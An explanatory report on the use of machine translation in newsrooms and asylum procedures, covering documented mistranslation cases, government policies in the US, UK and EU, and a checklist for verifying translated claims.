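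The checklist in Media Helping Media's *How newsrooms are applying AI rules* recommends that newsrooms write down what a check involves, name a human editor with final responsibility, and limit how much AI-assisted content one person has to check in a day. It also recommends regular, independent tests of the tools. According to Slator's *BBC Machine Translation*, the BBC's language teams have done a test of this kind, checking and correcting about 45,000 words of transcription and translation spread evenly across subjects that included politics.

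### Cost, speed and reach

If a desk publishes 40 translated articles a day with four quotations each, a bilingual editor who needs two minutes per quotation could check them all in 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is less than one shift. Comparing every article in full with its original, at half an hour each, would take 20 hours. Checking only the quotations would miss some softened paraphrases, but a newsroom that already employs someone who reads the language could manage it. This would be harder for an outlet that takes news from 15 languages, since it would need an editor for each.

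Editors who publish machine translations argue that the alternative is usually no translation at all. Fiona Crack of the BBC World Service calls the Polish service a "slimline and efficient way" of reaching new audiences, and says that the same model might support two or three more languages. The BBC had to fund the service from existing budgets while the World Service was cutting 130 jobs. By May 2026, it was reaching an average of 808,000 people a week, according to AIB. The BBC also presents the service as an answer to disinformation, a purpose that requires accurate quotations.

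Arnaud Aubron, who is in charge of new ventures at *Le Monde*, similarly says in Carzon's *Profitable by 2026* that the English edition would have been too ambitious to attempt without AI. The edition has 15,000 subscribers and created ten permanent jobs for journalists, though it also dropped the translation agency it had started with. Its success may be hard to copy, because *Le Monde* was already well known abroad and, in Aubron's words, "the news market remains stubbornly national".

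Small newsrooms may gain the most from machine translation. Enlace Latino NC, a Spanish-language site in North Carolina, had published for more than seven years before it launched an English newsletter in June 2025. The American Journalism Project's *How AI-assisted translation helps newsrooms reach new audiences* reports that the site uses a customised GPT to produce the newsletter twice a month from its Spanish stories, and that the newsletter has brought in new donors. This schedule leaves plenty of time for someone to check the quotations.

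CNTI cites a 2025 survey in which 65% of publishers were exploring AI translation but only 24% of audiences were interested in it. Some readers may not realize that translation would give them news they would value, since they have never been able to read the papers it comes from.

Machine translation can give readers whole articles that would otherwise not exist in Polish, which is a strong reason to accept a few clumsy sentences. That reason is weak for direct quotations, because a reporter can easily leave out the quotation marks. Laura Zelenko, who heads editorial standards at Bloomberg News, told the Columbia Journalism Review that every journalist is responsible for every word they publish. A reporter can't take that responsibility for a verb they can't read. On a breaking story, the London desk could immediately report that the president had promised to act against the people funding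 the strike, which is true whether the verb was "stop" or "crush", and add the quotation once a Spanish speaker had listened to the recording.

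## Machine translation in asylum cases

An asylum caseworker has to decide a claim from whatever is in the file, even if some of it can't be checked. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, applicants need a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. They have to explain what happened, who did it and why, often with few documents and in a language the caseworker doesn't know.

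### Where translation enters a claim

| Part of the claim | What needs translating | A known use of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | The applicant's account of events | Staff at a US detention centre used an app to fill in a form |
| Interview | Questions and answers | Border guards use apps to talk to people outside the formal interview |
| Evidence | Threats, party papers, letters from witnesses | A witness in a British case used ChatGPT |
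| Country reports | Foreign news, laws and official statements | Austrian officials use DeepL and chatbots |
| Social media | The applicant's posts | US officers had instructions to use Google Translate |

A slanted country report can affect everyone who flees the same government, whereas an error in an applicant's statement harms only that applicant. Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025) reports that Austrian authorities use DeepL for information on countries of origin. When researching these countries, the asylum authority also uses Perplexity, You.com, Copilot and PDF GPT, partly to draft translations. Asking a chatbot about a country is riskier than having it translate a report, since Waight and colleagues found that answers can favour governments that control the press, and many refugees come from countries with such governments.

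Officials may also read an applicant's social media posts. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) cites a 2019 ProPublica report that US immigration officers were instructed to use Google Translate to vet applicants' accounts. Translation errors in posts can have serious consequences, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder over a mistranslated "good morning".

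### Why small shifts matter

Suppose a Colombian applicant's file contains these four phrases, one from a threatening note and the others from a written statement.

| Spanish | Faithful English | Shifted English | What a caseworker might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Te vamos a quebrar* | We're going to kill you | We're going to break you | The threat was vague |
| *Repartía propaganda del partido* | I handed out party leaflets | I handed out advertising for the match | Politics had nothing to do with it |
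| *Llegaron los paras* | The paramilitaries came | The soldiers came | The applicant has changed the story about who did it |
| *Salía de noche a pegar carteles* | I used to go out at night to put up posters | He used to go out at night to put up posters | Somebody else was the activist |

*Quebrar* normally means "break", but in several Latin American countries it is also slang for "kill". *Partido* means both "party" and "match", and *salía* can mean "I went out", "he went out" or "she went out". A good system would get most of these right in a full paragraph, but a threatening note may be only four words long and provide little context.

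Caseworkers also compare what an applicant said at different times. US law allows a judge to disbelieve someone because of an inconsistency that isn't central to the claim. Suppose a machine translates an early interview and a later statement that share 40 details. If it has a 98% chance of translating each detail correctly, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in the 80 translations is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. Most of these errors would make the two English texts disagree, even though the applicant said the same thing twice.

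Machine translation could also plausibly make separate applicants' stories look copied. *The Automation of Deportation* (Browning, 2025) describes Asylum Text Analytics, a US government tool that searches applications for shared language patterns as a sign of copying. Machine translation tends to replace rare words with common ones, so two people from the same town who used the same app might describe the same raid in nearly the same English.

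### Claims that translation damaged

In the best-known case, a court rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim because her written statement seemed to mention companions during an event that she had told US officials she went through alone. In 2020, the translator Uma Mirkhail reviewed the documents and found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we". Mirkhail works with Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators who help migrants. Rest of World says the woman spoke Pashto, while Browning says the statement was in Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. Neither names the tool.

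In another case, a survivor of domestic violence described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but can also mean "my father" colloquially. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, the machine translated it as "my boss", and the woman was at first unable to get asylum. An abusive employer and an abusive father raise different legal questions, so the mistranslation changed both the persecutor and the kind of claim. Respond says its translators later helped win both this case and the Afghan woman's.

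Browning retells the *Guardian*'s account of "Carlos", a Brazilian who fled after a gang murdered his son in front of him. He couldn't read or write, and staff at a detention centre in California spoke only English and Spanish, so they used a translation app to complete his form. The app translated his home city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon", and his account began "YES THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON". That sentence is visibly garbled, but an official who reads a fluent mistranslation such as "we" or "my boss" has no reason to suspect an error.

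In October 2026, a British asylum tribunal considered a letter from a witness who said the applicant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes how the judge noticed an odd sentence at the end of the letter, offering to turn it into an affidavit or use "more neutral wording". The witness had first said that his daughter translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, the witness explained that he had written it in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and had his daughter compare the two versions. The judge found it unfortunate that the applicant's solicitors hadn't noticed.

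No one argued that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT was used, but the other side did argue that the witness's evidence went further than the applicant's own account of his involvement. Translation can cause this kind of discrepancy. If the Arabic word meant something closer to "committed" than "distinguished", the two accounts may have matched, and an Arabic speaker could have checked this quickly.

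### Dari, Pashto and Tigrinya

People often cite a figure of 40% for problems in Afghan cases, but it has two versions. In the Taipei Times (2023), Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, said one of its translators had estimated that machine translation caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, Respond's Muhammed Yaseen said he expected at least 40% of decisions to be wrong if authorities relied on machines. The first figure is one translator's estimate from his own cases and the second is a prediction, so neither measures how often machines make mistakes. Both also predate today's models.

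The translators' descriptions of specific errors are more useful. Yaseen found that tools couldn't handle some Dari words for relatives, or the military ranks that matter when former soldiers explain why the Taliban want to kill them. Browning adds that lawyers have seen names translated as months of the year, as well as wrong time frames.

Existing formal tests of machine translation are a poor guide to how well it handles asylum statements. Meta's NLLB covers Dari, Pashto and Tigrinya, the main language of many Eritrean refugees, and Meta tested it on sentences that professionals had translated from English web pages. A frightened person's dictated account, full of dialect and half-finished sentences, is much harder to translate. In Skorobogat and colleagues' test, even the best model did much worse when the chain of translations included languages such as Amharic. Tigrinya is related to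 Amharic but has far less text online, so models probably translate it no better.

An authority that wants to use a system for Tigrinya should test it on recordings and handwritten statements and have Eritrean translators judge the results. A vendor's list of supported languages doesn't show how well its system translates them. Rest of World saw an internal document in which The Big Word, a British translation company, listed Pashto and Dari among its "core" languages for government customers.

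### Error or slant?

The known cases look like plain errors. Changing "I" to "we" doesn't favour the Taliban over their opponents, and "beautiful horizon" doesn't favour any side. Whether machine translation also slants asylum texts appears to be unknown, because the published evidence consists of individual cases and translators' estimates and doesn't include a count of which side the shifts helped.

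A translation system could pass every test for political slant and still make errors that get truthful asylum applicants rejected. In news coverage, an error that helps the government may partly cancel out one that helps the opposition. In an asylum claim, an error that makes the story more dramatic doesn't offset one that makes it less dramatic, because both create contradictions that the caseworker may count against the applicant.

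Some shifts are unavoidable. Dari has separate words for a father's brother (*kaka*) and a mother's brother (*mama*), but English normally uses "uncle" for both. If an applicant's *kaka* died in 2019 and their *mama* hid them in 2021, the English can seem to describe one man who hid the applicant two years after he died. The translator should write "paternal uncle" and "maternal uncle", even though these terms sound stiff.

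Slant would be most likely where a government and its opponents use different names for the same thing. Followers of the late Turkish preacher Fethullah Gülen call their movement *Hizmet*, which means "service". The Turkish government calls it *FETÖ*, short for a name that includes the words "terrorist organisation". If a system translated an applicant's *Hizmet* as "the service", a caseworker might think of the army, while an indictment in the same file would still call the applicant a terrorist. Researchers could translate a few hundred applicants' statements and indictments and count how often shifts in meaning and omissions help each side.

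### What governments do

In the United States, official guidance has moved from warning against machine translation to encouraging it. In June 2023, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the immigration courts, said in *Language Access in Immigration Court* (2023) that tools such as Google Translate were not accurate enough for official documents or sworn statements, and that judges should not advise people to use them for court filings. The agency's acting director withdrew this guidance in February 2025. *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02* (Owen, 2025) objected to the guidance's "patronizing tone" and to sending judges to inspect detention-centre libraries, but gave no view on machine translation.

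The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) encouraged all federal agencies to consider AI and machine translation for communicating with people who speak little English. The guidance isn't specific to asylum, and it calls for "responsible use". The 2026 budget of the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, includes $1.4 million for AI in its mobile translation app, according to GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*.

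Far fewer people now get an asylum decision in the US. Romo (2026) reports in *Trump effectively ended asylum* that an asylum ban, mass firings and new legal manoeuvres have nearly ended the system, and that the Supreme Court will consider whether some of the changes deny people due process.

In 2023, the UK's Home Office sent some asylum applicants a questionnaire to answer in English within 20 working days. Many had to rely on machine translation or informal help. The Home Office now uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in every asylum decision, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. One searches country policy and the other summarises interview transcripts. Neither tool translates, but if an interpreter softens what an applicant says, a summary of the interview can soften it further.

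Officials removed 9% of the AI summaries of asylum interviews from the Home Office's pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that after the full launch in April 2026, 45 of the 203 summaries that officials checked (22%) failed. The two figures may not be comparable, because the Home Office hasn't published its marking form. Claimants can correct the interview record, but they never see the summary that the decision-maker reads.

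In Canada, using a translation tool has counted against people. Browning describes two immigration rulings, from 2017 and 2018, about whether a marriage was genuine. In one, the couple's use of a translation app suggested a language barrier too great for a real marriage. In the other, the tribunal took the use of a translation tool to mean that the applicant hadn't tried to learn English. These were not asylum cases, but they give applicants a reason to hide that they used a translation tool, which makes translation errors harder to find.

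### Interpreters, certificates and appeals

In the EU, asylum seekers have a right to human translation in personal interviews, but many other parts of the procedure have no rules on machine translation, according to Verfassungsblog. The US government pays for interpreters in deportation proceedings. Asylum applicants interviewed outside those proceedings have to bring their own, as Wright explains in a University of Chicago thesis. Those who can't afford an interpreter may bring a relative who speaks poor English.

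US immigration courts also require a signed certificate with every translated document. The translator must declare that they are competent and that the translation is accurate to the best of their abilities. This rule is a regulation, so it remained in force when the 2023 guidance was withdrawn. Someone who can't read Pashto can't honestly sign such a certificate for ChatGPT's output, but a bilingual person who has compared the output with the original probably can. The required wording doesn't mention machine translation, so the court may never learn that it was used.

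Another safeguard is the read-back, in which an interpreter reads the finished statement to applicants in their own language before they sign it. This could have caught the mistaken "we" in the Afghan woman's statement. The interpreter should be a person, because a machine can reverse its own error when it translates back, so the applicant would not hear it.

An appeal can correct a mistranslation only if the original words still exist. Letters usually survive, but speech isn't always recorded. The Marshall Project's *Immigration Courts Getting Lost in Translation* (2019) found that what a person says in their own language isn't legally part of the US hearing record. Everett (2023) quotes the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson's view that a bilingual transcript is the only accurate way to judge whether an interpreter was faithful. Without one, an applicant can't prove that the interpreter misreported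 what they said.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, including those that assess how reliable the evidence is. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. But the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, on the grounds that such work has very little effect on the later assessment. Recital 53, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example.

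That makes sense for an official who wants to know which of 50 papers are electricity bills. It makes much less sense for a threatening letter, since the translation may be the only version the decision-maker reads. The Act doesn't define "initial documents", and a recital can't override the articles, so a lawyer could argue that translating key evidence falls outside the exception. The exception also doesn't cover systems that profile people. An ordinary translation app used by an authority may not count as high-risk in the first place, because the label depends largely on what the provider intended the system for, and DeepL's makers built a general translation service.

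*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in asylum cases.

### Two police searches

Outside asylum cases, American courts have looked closely at police officers' use of Google Translate to ask drivers for permission to search. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes two rulings.

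In September 2017, a Kansas trooper typed "Can I search the car?" into Google Translate and showed Omar Cruz-Zamora the result, *"¿Puedo buscar el auto?"* The verb *buscar* usually means "look for", so the question was closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court excluded the drugs from evidence in 2018 because the consent wasn't clear and voluntary enough.

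In December 2018, a Pennsylvania trooper used Google Translate to talk with Vismani Canales Carmenates, passing a phone back and forth. The app skipped some of Carmenates's longer answers and turned part of another into "a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper didn't use the professionally translated consent forms he had in his car. In 2021, an appeals court agreed that Carmenates had not given valid consent.

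Asylum lawyers can use these rulings to argue that a plausible translation may still fail to convey what matters legally. But doubts about a translation help the driver in a criminal case, where the prosecution must prove that the driver consented, and can hurt asylum applicants, who have to prove their own claims. The judges in the police cases could also see what Google Translate had produced, while an immigration judge may have only the English.

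### When there is no interpreter

Refusing all machine translation would also harm applicants. The ACLU of Florida reports that immigration judges have ordered people back to the countries they fled because they couldn't complete the form in English, even when no language help was available. A flawed machine-translated draft is better than no draft for someone in that position. Demand for human translators can also rise suddenly. Requests for Afghan languages at Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, quadrupled in 2022.

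Human interpreters make serious mistakes too. The Marshall Project describes a Spanish interpreter who worked by phone and interpreted only about half of what people said at a hearing. The judge noticed and found a replacement only because she happened to speak Spanish.

Organisations that work with refugees disagree about how much to use machine translation. The Refugee Translation Project in New York doesn't use it, because its co-founder sees little advantage for people who already know the language. Tarjimly's chief operations officer accepts it only with human review. Both positions are reasonable for groups that have translators, but a lawyer whose client speaks a rare language may be unable to find one before a deadline.

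Machines are most useful for tasks where someone can still notice an error, such as arranging an appointment, finding out which language a person speaks or deciding which papers to send to a translator first. They can also draft a statement for a bilingual person to correct. They shouldn't conduct the interview or produce the final version of a sworn statement, and they can't help with an unwritten language unless they can process its speech.

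### Checking a translated claim

The checks for a political speech also work on a written threat or a party document. An asylum file needs extra checks because the applicant can answer questions and the file contains several accounts of the same events.

1. Keep the original of everything, including handwritten pages, screenshots and recordings. If a machine translated it, keep the unedited output and note the system and date.

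2. Ask how each English text came about. The lawyer should do this before filing, and read every letter to its last line. The question should be neutral, since a client who fears trouble may not mention ChatGPT.

3. Mark the words on which the claim depends. These are usually the ones for who did it, why they did it, what they threatened, what the applicant did or believed, and who else was there. Pronouns, relatives, ranks, dates and party names belong on the list.

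4. Have a translator who knows the applicant's dialect check those words against the original. A daughter's comparison, as in the British case, is better than nothing, but she has an obvious interest in the result. Some applicants will also want a translator from outside their own community, for fear that word will get back home.

5. Compare the originals before treating two accounts as inconsistent. If a caseworker sees "I was alone" in one text and "we hid" in the other, a translator should look up both passages before anyone asks the applicant to explain. An applicant who doesn't know about the error may invent a companion to satisfy the interviewer, which turns a translation error into a false statement.

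6. Have a human interpreter read the final statement back to the applicant, who can then correct it and sign. The interpreter should describe the difference wherever English forced a choice, as with *kaka* and *mama*.

7. If the authority refuses the claim, look for every translated word that the decision relies on. A new translation of a single sentence may be the strongest evidence on appeal.

Caseworkers should apply the same standard to evidence against an applicant. A machine translation of a Facebook post can justify asking a human translator to read the original, but not refusing the claim. Country reports should include a link to the foreign-language source and the name of the person or program that translated it, so that a lawyer can challenge the wording.

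Checking 30 marked words at two minutes each would take a translator an hour. If no translator is available before the deadline, the lawyer should ask for more time and say which language is causing the delay. US immigration judges can still extend deadlines, although the guidance on when to consider it is no longer in effect. If the judge refuses, the lawyer can file the machine translation with the original, label it as unchecked and list the doubtful words, so that an explanation is on record if a mistake is found later.
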